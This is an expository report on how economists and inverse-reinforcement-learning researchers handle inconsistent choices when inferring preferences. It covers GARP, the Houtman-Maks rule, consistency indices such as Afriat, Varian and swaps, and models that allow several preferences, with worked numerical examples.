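# Inconsistent choices as errors to discard or as draws from a stochastic preference model

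## Inconsistent choices and what a learner must assume about them

People who choose repeatedly among the same few options often contradict themselves. Economists encounter this when they try to infer a consumer's preferences from purchases, psychologists when they repeat a question in the laboratory, and computer scientists when they train a program on human choices so that it will act as people want. All three must decide how to interpret the contradictions before they can work out what the person values.

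Suppose someone picks A over B, then B over C, then C over A, and then picks B when offered A and B again. A *menu* is the set of options from which a person makes one choice, and an *observation* is a record of one menu and the option the person picked from it. The example has four observations but only three menus, because the menu of A and B occurs twice. A *preference* is a complete and transitive ranking of the options. Complete means that it ranks every pair, possibly as a tie. Transitive means that if it puts A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it puts A at least as high as C. Observations are *consistent*, or rationalizable, if maximising a single preference could have produced all of them.

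The four observations are inconsistent in two ways. The two picks from A and B conflict directly, and the first three picks form a revealed-preference cycle. Economists say that a person reveals a preference for an option by choosing it when another was available, and a cycle is a chain of such preferences that leads back to the first option. Here the chain puts A above B, B above C and C above A, which no ranking can do.

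A person who was indifferent between A, B and C could produce all four observations by picking whatever was nearest. In a passage quoted in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025), Davidson and Marschak (1959) considered treating every inconsistency as indifference. They also warned that indifference would then turn up almost everywhere. If any contradiction can be explained as a tie, no set of menu choices is ever inconsistent. *Testing for Rationality* (Dean, 2015) avoids this by assuming that people strictly prefer what they choose to everything else on the menu. The data are then consistent exactly when they contain no cycle, and a plain reversal counts as a cycle of two.

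### Cycles in purchases

A shopper's menu is a budget, meaning every bundle of goods they can afford at the going prices. Buying bundle A when bundle B costs no more reveals a preference for A over B. If B costs less, the preference is strict, provided that more is better, because the shopper could have bought B and something else. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) holds when no cycle of revealed preferences contains a strict one. Afriat proved in 1967 that a continuous utility function that increases with the quantity of goods can account for a set of purchases if and only if the purchases satisfy GARP.

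Dean gives a violation that needs only two purchases. A consumer has 10 to spend on two goods, say apples and pears. When each costs 2, the consumer buys one apple and four pears. When apples cost 3 and pears 1, the consumer buys three apples and one pear.

| Bundle | Cost when apples are 2 and pears 2 | Cost when apples are 3 and pears 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 apple, 4 pears | 10 (bought) | 7 |
| 3 apples, 1 pear | 8 | 10 (bought) |

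On each occasion the consumer could have bought the other bundle and had money left over. So each bundle must be strictly better than the other, which is impossible. The choices look odd even without any theory, because the consumer bought more apples when apples became more expensive.

Other violations are much smaller. In *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024) construct a consumer with 12 to spend who first buys 4 units of each of two goods at prices 2 and 1, and then buys 2 and 5 units at prices 1 and 2. The second bundle would have cost 9 at the first prices, and the first bundle would have cost exactly 12 at the second prices, so the two purchases violate GARP. If the consumer had first bought about 3.997 and 4.007 units, also for 12, that bundle would have cost 12.01 at the second prices. This is more than the consumer had, so there would be no violation.

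A difference of less than a hundredth of a unit can determine whether a person passes a consistency test. One mistake is enough to make a long record of choices fail, and Dean remarks that real data almost always fail. A result of "inconsistent" therefore doesn't distinguish someone who once picked the wrong item from someone with no stable preferences.

### Where contradictions come from

The person who picked B the second time may have made a *choice error*, which is a choice that does not maximise the preference the analyst attributes to them. They may have misread a label, for example, or stopped searching before reaching the better option. Or they may have chosen as intended, and someone may have recorded the wrong option. The data look the same in both cases.

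Preferences can also vary with unrecorded circumstances. In Dean's example, whether someone prefers an umbrella to a bicycle depends on the rain, so an analyst who does not know the weather sees a reversal. Sometimes the circumstance is the menu itself, as when an option looks more generous because the alternative is mean. This distinction will matter later because, unlike the weather, such a contrast does not vary independently of the menu.

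Some people vary their answers on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave subjects the same choice between two lotteries three times in a row and told them in advance that it would be repeated. Even so, 71% of the subjects switched on at least some questions. Most of those who switched said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge.

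Luce and Raiffa suggested in 1957 that cycles often arise when people force themselves to choose between things they cannot compare. Dohmen and Gerasimou cite three later experiments that give this some support, in which people who were free not to choose were significantly more consistent than people who had to. In their own experiment, subjects could put off a choice at a small expected cost, but only about a quarter of the 308 subjects made all 75 decisions as if they were maximising a single ranking that allowed ties.

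Being undecided is different from being indifferent, although both can make a person alternate between A and B. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation and stochastic choice*, separate the two and add a third explanation, experimentation. Each explanation leads to a different way of judging which options leave the person better off. An indifferent person is equally well off with either option. Someone who is experimenting has a favourite but occasionally departs from it, so the rarer choice is worse for them, at least by their current preferences. An undecided person may have no ranking of A and B to recover.

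### From choices to values

The analyst sees only "A, and later B" whether the person slipped, hedged, changed their mind or could not decide, so the four observations can't show which of these explanations is true. To infer values from choices, a learner (an analyst or a program) needs a *behaviour model*, an assumption about how a person's values produce their choices.

Repeated choices do not make the assumption unnecessary. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) explains why someone who picks x over y four times in five may not prefer x. If the person's utilities fluctuate, x might be better by 1 unit on four occasions in five and y better by 9 on the fifth. The person then picks x 80% of the time, yet y is better by 1 unit on average. The inference from "usually chosen" to "preferred" holds if the fluctuations are symmetric around their average, but nobody can check that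 from the choices, because nobody observes utility. The problem also arises in applied work. *Time Will Tell* points to a data set that Buschena and Zilberman analysed in 2000. When noise was assumed to be the same size in every choice, the data favoured alternatives to expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. The alternatives did no better than expected utility theory once the size of the noise could differ between choices.

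In two studies, richer data helped by replacing a strong assumption with a more plausible one, but some assumption was still needed. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can often reveal which option a person prefers without any assumption about the shape of the noise, but they assume that people decide faster when the difference in utility is larger. Agranov and Ortoleva had to assume that tastes stay fixed while the same question is asked three times in a row in order to treat the answers as evidence of deliberate randomising. They acknowledge that their test cannot rule out a model in which utility receives a new shock at each repetition.

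Computer scientists study the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from an agent's behaviour. This is useful because for many tasks, such as cleaning a table, nobody knows how to write the reward down. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps. Choosing from a menu is the simplest case, a single choice that doesn't affect later ones. Even when an agent makes no errors, more than one reward function can fit its behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for every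 action is compatible with any behaviour.

Agents who are not flawless make matters considerably worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things: a reward function, and a "planner" that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. They assume that the learner already knows everything the person would do in every situation. (This includes a person who seems to choose at random, since the whole history can count as part of the situation.) The learner can still explain the behaviour in at least these ways:

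- the person wants exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds in getting it;
- the person wants the exact opposite, and always picks the worst action available;
- the person wants nothing, and would act the same way whatever the rewards were.

All of these explanations fit the observed behaviour perfectly, and for any reward function there is some planner that yields the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this, because the absurd explanations above are among the simplest, and any sensible account of a person has a counterpart of about the same complexity with the reward reversed. Their argument about simplicity is not a full proof, because simplicity depends on the language used to write the explanation, and they have to assume a "reasonable" language. The point about fit does not depend on that assumption.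 A learner needs some assumption that observation cannot supply, such as that people choose what they want more often than not.

A learner's assumption about inconsistent choices can change which preference it infers from them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulated a person who ate at a donut store on two days out of three and at a vegetarian cafe on the other. A learner that treated departures from the best choice as random noise inferred that the person preferred donuts. Another learner, given the same choices, allowed for the possibility that the person valued the cafe more from a distance but gave in to temptation when the donuts were close by. It put the probability that the person preferred the cafe at 0.59, which only weakly supports that conclusion.

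Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define *misspecification* as a difference between the assumed behaviour model and the process that produced the choices. They expect every practical model to be misspecified, because a complete one would require answers to most of the open questions in psychology. It would therefore be useful to know which simplifications do little harm.

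Three ways of handling inconsistent choices are widely used. The Houtman-Maks rule keeps the largest consistent subset of the observations and treats the others as errors. In the opening example, it discards the first pick of A over B and leaves the ranking B, C, A. A random utility model keeps all four observations and treats each as the best choice under a new preference drawn from a distribution that does not depend on the menu. A Boltzmann-rational model also keeps all four, but in it the person has one fixed utility function and is more likely to choose better options than worse ones.

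Random utility and Boltzmann rationality can lead to the same formula for how often a person picks each option. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive it from shocks to preference that the person feels but the analyst cannot see, while researchers in inverse reinforcement learning derive it by adding a reward for mixing one's actions. Even if the formula fit the choices perfectly, we could not tell from the fit whether a person who picked B the second time wanted B at that moment.

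### One person and many

Choices pooled from many people can be inconsistent even when each person's choices are consistent. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority choices form a cycle. Dean notes that the same can happen in a household, where one shopping record may mix the preferences of several members.

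The two sorts of variation can also produce identical totals. Suppose that 70% of the answers in a pooled data set favour A over B. This could be because 70% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, or because everyone chooses A 70% of the time. If the analyst asks each person twice, nobody in the first group changes their answer, but about 42% of people in the second do (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Discarding the minority answers might be reasonable in the second group, but in the first it removes the considered views of 30% of people, who made no mistake. This is a practical danger when developers train language models on human comparisons, because those comparisons come from many raters.

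According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, the utility function that an analyst recovers from a random utility model describes either one person's true preferences or the average preferences of a population, depending on how the analyst interprets the randomness. This makes the models easy to misread. In the standard model that Rawat and Rust describe, the unobserved shocks are new at every choice, so a vegetarian who declines the steak on every visit looks like someone whose shock happened to go against steak each time. An analyst can do better by giving each person their own utility function, but this requires a record of who made which choice.

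## Keeping the largest consistent set of choices and discarding the rest

The Houtman-Maks rule assumes that a person has a single preference and departs from it as rarely as the data allow. Suppose there are N observations. Give each one a switch v, which is 1 if the analyst keeps the observation and 0 if the analyst discards it. The analyst sets the switches to make

(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

as large as possible, on the condition that the observations kept are consistent. The largest value is the Houtman-Maks score. Fully consistent data score 1, and a score of 0.9 means that the analyst has to discard a tenth of the observations. (Some authors report the share discarded instead.)

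Here is an example with six observations and four options.

| Observation | Menu | Choice | Revealed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A | A over B |
| 2 | B, C | B | B over C |
| 3 | A, C | C | C over A |
| 4 | A, B, D | A | A over B, A over D |
| 5 | C, D | D | D over C |
| 6 | B, D | B | B over D |

Observations 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Observation 4 also puts A over B, so it can replace observation 1 in that cycle. Three more cycles pass through D: observations 4, 5 and 3; observations 1, 6, 5 and 3; and observations 4, 6, 5 and 3. Every cycle contains observation 3, because no other observation puts C over A. The other five fit the ranking A, B, D, C. Discarding any other single observation would leave at least one cycle. The score is therefore 5/6, and the analyst concludes that the person ranks the options A, B, D, C and made an error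 when they picked C over A.

A discarded choice has no influence on the ranking. This makes the rule robust to an occasional slip, but the analyst also loses any information the choice held about the person.

### Finding the largest subset

Listing the cycles is easy with six observations, but 50 observations have more than a million billion subsets to consider. Dean notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method guaranteed to stay fast as the number of observations grows.

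The economist Koo had already worked out the size of the largest consistent subset for household food purchases. Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, showed how to find every subset of that size. They draw each purchase as a point, with an arrow from one purchase to another if the first is revealed preferred to the second, and then remove as few points as possible to eliminate all cycles. Their program picks a point and creates two branches, one that removes the point and one that keeps it. It splits each branch again in the same way, and abandons any branch that can no longer match the best solution found so far. This avoids checking many of the subsets but can still take very long.

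Heufer and Hjertstrand (2014), in *Consistent Subsets*, rewrote the problem so that standard optimisation software can solve it. Besides a switch, each purchase i gets a utility number U_i for the bundle bought. The utilities must respect the preferences that a purchase reveals, but only if the analyst keeps that purchase. The difficulty is to express this "only if" in linear inequalities. Let m_i be the amount spent on purchase i and c_ij what bundle j would have cost on that occasion. Let ψ_ij be 1 if U_i is at least as large as U_j and 0 otherwise. One of their conditions is

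v_i m_i − c_ij < ψ_ij A_i,

where A_i is any number larger than m_i. If the analyst keeps purchase i and bundle j was affordable, the left side is zero or more. Then ψ_ij has to be 1, so bundle i must have at least as much utility as bundle j. If the analyst discards the purchase, v_i is 0, the left side is negative, and the condition holds whatever the utilities are. Three similar conditions do the rest. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, a type of problem for which good solvers exist, and the answer is exact.

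Heufer and Hjertstrand also adapted a faster method for choices between bundles of only two goods. In that case, every violation of GARP includes a pair of purchases that directly contradict each other, so the method can ignore longer cycles. It repeatedly discards the purchase that conflicts with the most others. In rare cases, it discards more purchases than necessary.

They tested both methods on an experiment in which 93 people had each made 50 choices. The original experimenters had called the computation intensive "even for moderately large data sets" and had failed to find a solution for six people. The integer programme solved every case within 3.3 seconds, and the two-good method within 0.4 seconds. Computation time is therefore no longer an obstacle for problems of this size, although it might be for many thousands of choices from one person.

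### What people score, and what a coin would score

*Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (Choi, Fisman and colleagues, 2007) reports that experiment. In each of 50 rounds, a subject divided tokens between two accounts by clicking a point on a line. The computer then selected one account at random, and the subject earned the tokens in it if that round counted for payment. The slope and position of the line changed randomly from round to round, so the number of tokens a subject had to give up in one account to add one to the other also changed. The lines crossed often, which gave subjects many chances to make inconsistent choices.

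Choi and colleagues found that most subjects violated GARP, but that most were close to perfect consistency. Reports of such experiments usually give the Afriat index, also called the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how far the analyst must shrink all of a person's budgets before the violations disappear. The average in this experiment was 0.937, meaning that budgets had to shrink by an average of 6.3%.

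Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, reanalysed an experiment by Harbaugh, Krause and Berry in which 128 people chose bundles of two goods from 11 menus. Younger participants were less consistent, with 74% of the seven-year-olds violating GARP, compared with 38% of the eleven-year-olds and 35% of the 21-year-olds. The Houtman-Maks rule discards nothing for the 70 people who were consistent. For three of the others whom Apesteguia and Ballester discuss in detail, it discards two or three of the 11 choices.

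These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what someone who chose at random would score. When people choose between two options at a time, the Houtman-Maks score is always at least one half, because every choice fits either a given ranking or its reverse, so one of the two must fit at least half of the choices. Someone who tosses a coin ten times to choose between A and B will score 0.62 on average. If they toss a coin once for each of the three pairs from A, B and C, six of the eight possible outcomes are consistent and score 1, while the other two are cycles and score 2/3, so the average is 0.92. A score of 0.9 is therefore well above the random average in the first case but slightly below it in the second.

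Dean suggests subtracting the average score of a random chooser from the actual score. The difference is how much more of the data is consistent than would be expected by chance. A perfectly consistent person gets 0.38 with the ten repetitions and 0.08 with the three pairs. If no two menus have an option in common, no contradiction is possible, so everyone scores 1 and the difference is always zero.

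Budget experiments do much better in this respect. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China each made 22 decisions like those in Choi and colleagues' experiment, with 11 possible allocations in each. Their average Afriat index was 0.941, and 28% had no violations. Only 1.5% of simulated random choosers scored above 0.9.

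They also had data on the same customers' purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months. If the share of choices an analyst has to discard reflected how reliably a person pursues their preferences, people who were consistent in the experiment should also have been consistent in the shop. But the correlation between consistency in the experiment and in the shop was close to zero for the Houtman-Maks score and for each of the three other indices they tried.

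Part of the reason may be measurement, since the researchers had to construct each month's budget from average prices, while in the experiment they set it themselves. But scores were only weakly correlated within the supermarket data too. The correlations of the Afriat index ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 between separate pairs of food categories, and from 0.11 to 0.19 between separate pairs of years. They were higher among three experimental tasks done by another 302 customers, at 0.25 to 0.41.

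Some of the supermarket violations may not have been errors. Preferences for meat and vegetables in spring differed from those in autumn and winter by more than chance would explain, and preferences at mealtimes likewise differed from those at other times of day. An analyst who pools such purchases and keeps the largest consistent subset would discard some purchases that suited the season. In the experiment, subjects were more consistent in the second half than in the first, which looks more like learning the task. A learner should therefore not assume that the error rate it estimates for someone in one setting holds in another.

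### When several subsets tie

In the six-observation example, only one subset of five was consistent. Had the person made only the first three choices, the analyst could break the cycle by discarding any one of them:

- without observation 1, the ranking is B, C, A;
- without observation 2, it is C, A, B;
- without observation 3, it is A, B, C.

The score is 2/3 in each case, but each ranking has a different best option. If a program returns only one of the subsets, the inferred preference may depend on the program's search order.

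An analyst can respond by accepting only what all the largest subsets agree on, or by collecting more data. The first option is safe but can leave very little, and in this example it leaves nothing. In the four-observation example that opened this report, more data helped, because the second choice from A and B broke the tie in favour of the ranking B, C, A. But that single choice determined the entire ranking, and A came last even though the person had once picked it over B.

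Other indices can also lead to different conclusions from the same data. Chen, Lanier and Quah consider a consumer whose two purchases conflict, and add a third bundle that was affordable on the first occasion and contains more of both goods than the second purchase. All the methods they compare therefore rank the third bundle above the second purchase. The Afriat index also ranks the first purchase above the second. Least squares, which looks for the consistent purchases closest to the actual ones, ranks the third bundle above the first purchase. The Houtman-Maks rule yields no further ranking of the three, so here it at least makes the ambiguity visible.

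### When a violation is trivial

When two purchases contradict each other, this method discards one of them, whether the consumer wasted a penny or half their income. Dean compares the buyer of apples and pears from the previous section with a second consumer, whose first purchase was two apples and three pears instead of one apple and four pears. Their second purchases were the same, and both consumers spent 10 each time. At the second purchase, the first consumer's earlier bundle would have cost 7, and the second consumer's would have cost 9. The second consumer's contradiction is clearly milder, but both consumers have a Houtman-Maks score of 1/2.

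Several indices account for the size of a violation. The table shows what each index measures and its value for each of the two consumers.

| Index | What it measures | First consumer | Second consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houtman-Maks | share of observations to discard | 50% | 50% |
| Afriat | how far to shrink all budgets, by the same percentage | 20% | 10% |
| Varian | average shrinkage, if each budget can shrink by a different percentage | 10% | 5% |
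| Minimum cost | cheapest set of revealed preferences to give up, as a share of all spending | 10% | 5% |

The first consumer's two choices contradict each other as long as each bundle counts as affordable when the other was chosen. On the first occasion, the other bundle cost 8 out of a budget of 10, so shrinking both budgets by 20% removes the contradiction. Shrinking only the first budget by 20% also removes it, so the Varian index, taken as the average reduction over the two occasions, is 10%.

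With more data, the indices diverge. The Afriat index depends only on the worst violation, so one bizarre choice can ruin a person's score, and twenty smaller violations on top of it make no difference. The Varian index adds up the adjustments needed on different occasions. Dean and Martin's minimum-cost index works with individual revealed preferences rather than whole observations. If someone picks A from a menu of four, the Houtman-Maks rule must keep or discard the whole choice, but the minimum-cost method can drop "A over B" and keep "A over C" and "A over D". It also breaks cycles at the lowest total cost. If the three steps of a cycle involve price differences of $1, $1 and $10, the minimum cost is $1, while the "money pump" index, which adds up what a trader could extract from the whole cycle, is $12.

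All of these need a measure of how bad each violation is, and prices can provide one only when people are choosing what to buy. Choices between two holiday photographs or two chatbot answers involve no prices. Apesteguia and Ballester point out that even where prices exist, the difference in price need not match how much better one option is for the person than another. The Houtman-Maks rule can be applied without prices because it uses only the choices.

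The indices often rank people in a similar order. In the experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues, the rank correlation of the Houtman-Maks score was 0.76 with the Afriat index and 0.78 with the minimum-cost index. In the supermarket data, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.79. This is reassuring for comparing how consistent people are, but it doesn't show that the indices lead to the same preferences.

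### When a tiny change moves the score

The consumer in the previous section bought 4 units of each of two goods, and then 2 units of one and 5 of the other. A change of less than a hundredth of a unit in the first purchase would have made these choices satisfy GARP and raised the Houtman-Maks score from 1/2 to 1.

Chen, Lanier and Quah show that this is not a peculiarity of the Houtman-Maks rule. They call an index accurate if it gives a perfect score exactly when some continuous and increasing utility function can explain the purchases, and continuous if small changes in the purchases produce only small changes in the index. No index can be both. Their example proves it. Let the first purchase be

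(4 − 1/(3n), 4 + 2/(3n))

for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At the first prices, 2 and 1, this always costs exactly 12. At the second prices, 1 and 2, it costs 12 + 1/n, which is more than the 12 the consumer had to spend. The data therefore satisfy GARP for every n, and an accurate index has to give a perfect score each time. As n grows, the purchase approaches (4, 4), so a continuous index has to give a perfect score there too. But with (4, 4) the data violate GARP, so the index is not accurate.

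Analysts have to choose between accuracy and continuity. The Houtman-Maks index is accurate, but it can jump when the data change slightly. The Afriat, Varian and least-squares indices are continuous, so they give some inconsistent data a perfect score. In the example, shrinking the budgets by any amount, however small, removes the contradiction, so the Afriat index registers no waste. Chen, Lanier and Quah show that the continuous indices give inconsistent data a perfect score only when an arbitrarily small change in the purchases would make the data consistent. This is a mild fault if the data contain one such cycle. If a person's choices contain many, a continuous index still can't distinguish that person from someone who is fully consistent, whereas the Houtman-Maks score can.

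The problem comes from the shape of the set of consistent data, and narrower assumptions about utility can remove it. For example, if the analyst assumes that people maximise expected utility and dislike risk, an index can be both accurate and continuous.

The objection is serious for shopping data, where people choose within budgets, but weak for most data on choices between a few separate options. A choice between separate options can't change slightly, so the natural small change to the data is in how often each observation occurs. Apesteguia and Ballester show that the Houtman-Maks index is continuous in this sense and the Afriat index is not. If the share of contradictory choices falls from 1% to 0.1%, the share to discard falls with it, while the Afriat index still depends on the worst violation, however rare.

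### From a score to a preference

To infer what a person values, the analyst needs a utility function as well as a score. Chen, Lanier and Quah find that for purchases there is usually no best-fitting utility function. They define a loss that measures how badly each utility function explains the data, and an index is the lowest loss that utility functions can approach. For the Varian and least-squares losses, and for a version of the swaps loss described below, no continuous and increasing utility function reaches the index if the data violate GARP. For the Afriat loss, hardly any inconsistent data have a best-fitting function. In the example with (4, 4), there are utility functions under which the consumer wasted 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of the budget, but none under which they wasted nothing.

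Of the standard losses for purchases, only the Houtman-Maks loss always yields a best-fitting utility function. It counts discarded observations, so it can take only whole-number values, and some utility function always reaches the lowest one. As the ties show, though, it may yield many conflicting ones.

For the other losses, Chen, Lanier and Quah propose counting one bundle as better than another if every utility function that fits well enough ranks it higher. They used this criterion to estimate how much more of other drinks American households would need to make up for a 25% cut in soda. The estimates were broadly similar under the Afriat, Varian and Houtman-Maks losses, and the ranges were narrowest under the Varian loss.

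### Counting how many better options a person passed over

On short menus, the choice of index can reverse a ranking. Apesteguia and Ballester propose the *swaps index*, which measures the size of an error without using prices. For a given ranking, the analyst counts how many options on each menu rank above the one chosen. The average count across all observations is the loss, and the analyst takes the ranking with the smallest loss. Picking the worst of ten options adds nine swaps and picking the second best adds one, whereas the Houtman-Maks rule counts each as one error.

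Suppose a person chooses five times from A, B and C, picking A three times and B twice. They then choose once from B and C, and pick C. These are the totals for all six rankings:

| Ranking | Observations discarded | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | **3** |
| A, C, B | **2** | 4 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 7 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 7 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 8 |

The Houtman-Maks rule ranks the options A, C, B, and the swaps index ranks them A, B, C. Both put A first, so both treat the two choices of B from the full menu as errors. The Houtman-Maks rule discards those two choices, which leaves the single choice of C over B to decide the order of B and C. The swaps index still uses the two choices of B. C was also available each time, so ranking C above B would make both errors larger.

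If every menu has two options, the two methods always agree, because at most one option can rank above the chosen one and so every error is exactly one swap. The choice of method therefore makes no difference for comparisons of two answers, the usual form of human feedback on language models, but it can matter when people pick the best of several.

Apesteguia and Ballester give a condition under which the swaps index recovers a person's true ranking. For any two options, the person must choose the better one more often than the worse one, counting all the menus that contain both. This holds, for example, if each option has a fixed utility plus an independent error, and all the errors follow the same distribution. The six observations above meet the condition for the ranking A, B, C, but the Houtman-Maks rule still gives a different ranking. The condition can fail when people overlook options.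 Someone who rarely notices the best option will rarely choose it, so the swaps index may rank it too low.

In the data from Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, the two indices put the 58 inconsistent people in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but they can still rank individuals differently. The Houtman-Maks rule discards two of subject 119's 11 choices and three of subject 60's, so subject 119 looks more consistent. But subject 119's two errors amount to five swaps, while subject 60's three errors amount to only three, because each was one swap away from the best choice.

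## Allowing several preferences before calling a choice an error

The Houtman-Maks rule allows one preference and counts every choice that does not fit it as an error. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, instead assume that people never make errors and look for the smallest number of preferences that can explain every choice.

One of their examples, from Luce and Raiffa (1957), is a customer who orders chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking fits both choices, but two rankings do, one with chicken above steak and one with steak above chicken. The economist Amartya Sen suggested that the customer switches because frog's legs on the menu are a sign of how good the other dishes are, in which case neither choice was a mistake.

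Suppose there are N options and the analyst knows what the person picks from every possible menu. A set of rankings explains the choices if, on every menu, the option picked is the best available according to at least one ranking. Kalai and colleagues consider an explanation less meaningful the more rankings it needs.

N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain a person's choices. The proof uses an option b that the person does not pick from the full menu. Each of the other N − 1 options gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. If the person picks something other than b from a menu, the ranking with that option on top explains the choice. If they pick b, the menu can't be the full one, so it lacks some option x, and the ranking that starts with x has b as the best of what remains.

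Kalai and colleagues also prove that the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks to zero as N grows. Needing only a few rankings is therefore good evidence of structure when the analyst has seen choices from every menu, but weak evidence when the record is short. For example, the six observations in the previous section need only two rankings. The ranking A, B, D, C explains five of them, and any ranking with C above A and B explains the sixth, the choice of C over A.

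### Simple habits that need many rankings

Suppose someone always orders the second-cheapest wine, perhaps because they believe the cheapest is undrinkable. Call four wines A, B, C and D, from cheapest to dearest. Two rankings are enough to explain what this person orders from every possible list:

- B, A, D, C
- C, D, A, B

Neither ranking resembles anything the person wants. The number of rankings needed also grows with the number of wines. Kalai and colleagues show that it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of wines, rounded up, so eight wines need three rankings and 50 need six.

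Explaining a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale takes far more rankings. With 100 candidates, it takes more than 40 and at most 91. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed considerations, which the voter balances every time, would explain this behaviour better. Their method cannot represent balancing, because a single ranking decides each choice. Ambrus and Rozen, in *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, study models in which several utility functions combine in every choice. These models have the same weakness more severely, because many of them can fit any behaviour unless the analyst limits the number of utility functions in advance.

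Kalai and colleagues call their own approach crude. The two-ranking account of the dinner is convincing partly because it is so easy to say when each ranking applies, and the number of rankings doesn't reflect this. An analyst who wants to separate errors from preferences faces a more basic problem. If a customer misreads the menu and orders a dish they hate, the method may have to add a preference for that dish.

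### Charging for each extra preference

Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, which a journal published in 2019, allows for several preferences and for errors. Let k be the number of preferences, and let ε_k be the number of choices that even the best set of k preferences leaves unexplained. The analyst chooses the k that minimises

k + λε_k.

An extra preference is worth adding only if it explains more than 1/λ choices that would otherwise count as errors.

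Both extremes are special cases. If λ is below 1/ε₁, even explaining every remaining choice would not justify a second preference, so the analyst keeps one, as under the Houtman-Maks rule. If λ is above 1, a preference is worth adding even if it explains only one more choice, so the analyst adds preferences until every choice is explained, as Kalai and colleagues do. In the six-observation example, a second preference explains exactly one more choice, so the answer changes from one preference to two at λ = 1.

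Liang illustrates the rule with a larger version of the dinner. A restaurant has ten main dishes, and each menu offers at least two of them. Half of the possible menus also list frog's legs, which nobody orders. Customers rank the main dishes one way when the menu lists frog's legs and the opposite way when it doesn't. They sometimes make mistakes, but on any menu, at least 86% of their choices are the best dish under the ranking that applies. The table shows how many of 1,000 choices would remain unexplained on average.

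| Preferences allowed | Choices unexplained | Further choices explained by the last preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 533.5 | 466.5 |
| 2 | 69.4 | 464.1 |
| 3 | 37.2 | 32.2 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 32.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

One preference explains 47% of the choices, two explain 93%, and each further preference adds at most about 3%. With 1,000 choices, the rule therefore correctly selects two preferences at any penalty from about 33 to 464 choices per preference. Liang treats six preferences as a perfect fit, although on average they still miss 0.04% of the choices.

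Either extreme would mislead the analyst. If the analyst allows only one preference, 53% of the choices look like errors, and the customers seem very confused even though they mostly got what they wanted. If the analyst allows six, four of them are only slips, and a customer served the best dish under one of those four would get a dish that isn't at the top of either of their real rankings.

### When the rule finds the right number

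Liang's main theorem gives conditions under which the rule recovers the true number of preferences, K. In the theorem's model, a person has K preferences and acts on one of them at each choice. How often they act on each may depend on the menu, as in the restaurant example. With probability at most p, they make an error and choose what maximises some other preference.

The preferences also have to disagree often enough in the data. Suppose K different options are each chosen once, with all K available each time. No single ranking can explain any two of these choices, so explaining them all takes K preferences. The *differentiation*, d, is the number of non-overlapping groups like this per observation, in a very long record without errors. It can't exceed 1/K, since each group contains K observations. If someone has two opposite rankings and uses each half the time, every choice can be paired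 with a conflicting one and d is 1/2. If two preferences agree on every menu the analyst offers, d is zero, and no amount of data from those menus will show that there are two.

The theorem requires that

p ≤ d(1 − p)^K.

The analyst then sets 1/λ to the number of observations, n, times a number between the two sides of this inequality. As n grows, the probability that the rule returns K approaches 1.

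The proof turns the problem into one of colouring a graph. Draw a dot for each observation, and link any set of dots that no single ranking can explain together. Now colour the dots so that no linked set is all one colour. Each colour corresponds to a preference, so k preferences can explain everything exactly when k colours are enough. What remains is to show that the price is too high for more than K colours and too low for fewer:

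- Once the analyst removes the errors, K colours are enough for the remaining dots. Errors make up at most a share p of the data, apart from chance variation that becomes negligible as n grows. An extra colour could therefore only save about pn dots, which is less than its price.
- Without errors there would be about dn separate groups of K dots in which every dot conflicts with every other. A group survives if none of its K choices is an error, which has probability (1 − p)^K. About d(1 − p)^K n groups are left, and each loses at least one dot for every colour taken away. That is more than the price of a colour.

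The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of preferences rises. Even if the preferences disagree as much as possible, the error rate has to be below about 27% with two preferences, 10% with five, and 5% with ten. Liang notes that a better proof might relax these limits.

Computing ε_k can also be slow. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, linked the search for the fewest preferences to a graph problem and showed that the search is NP-complete when any collection of menus is allowed. Analysts may have to accept approximations for large data sets.

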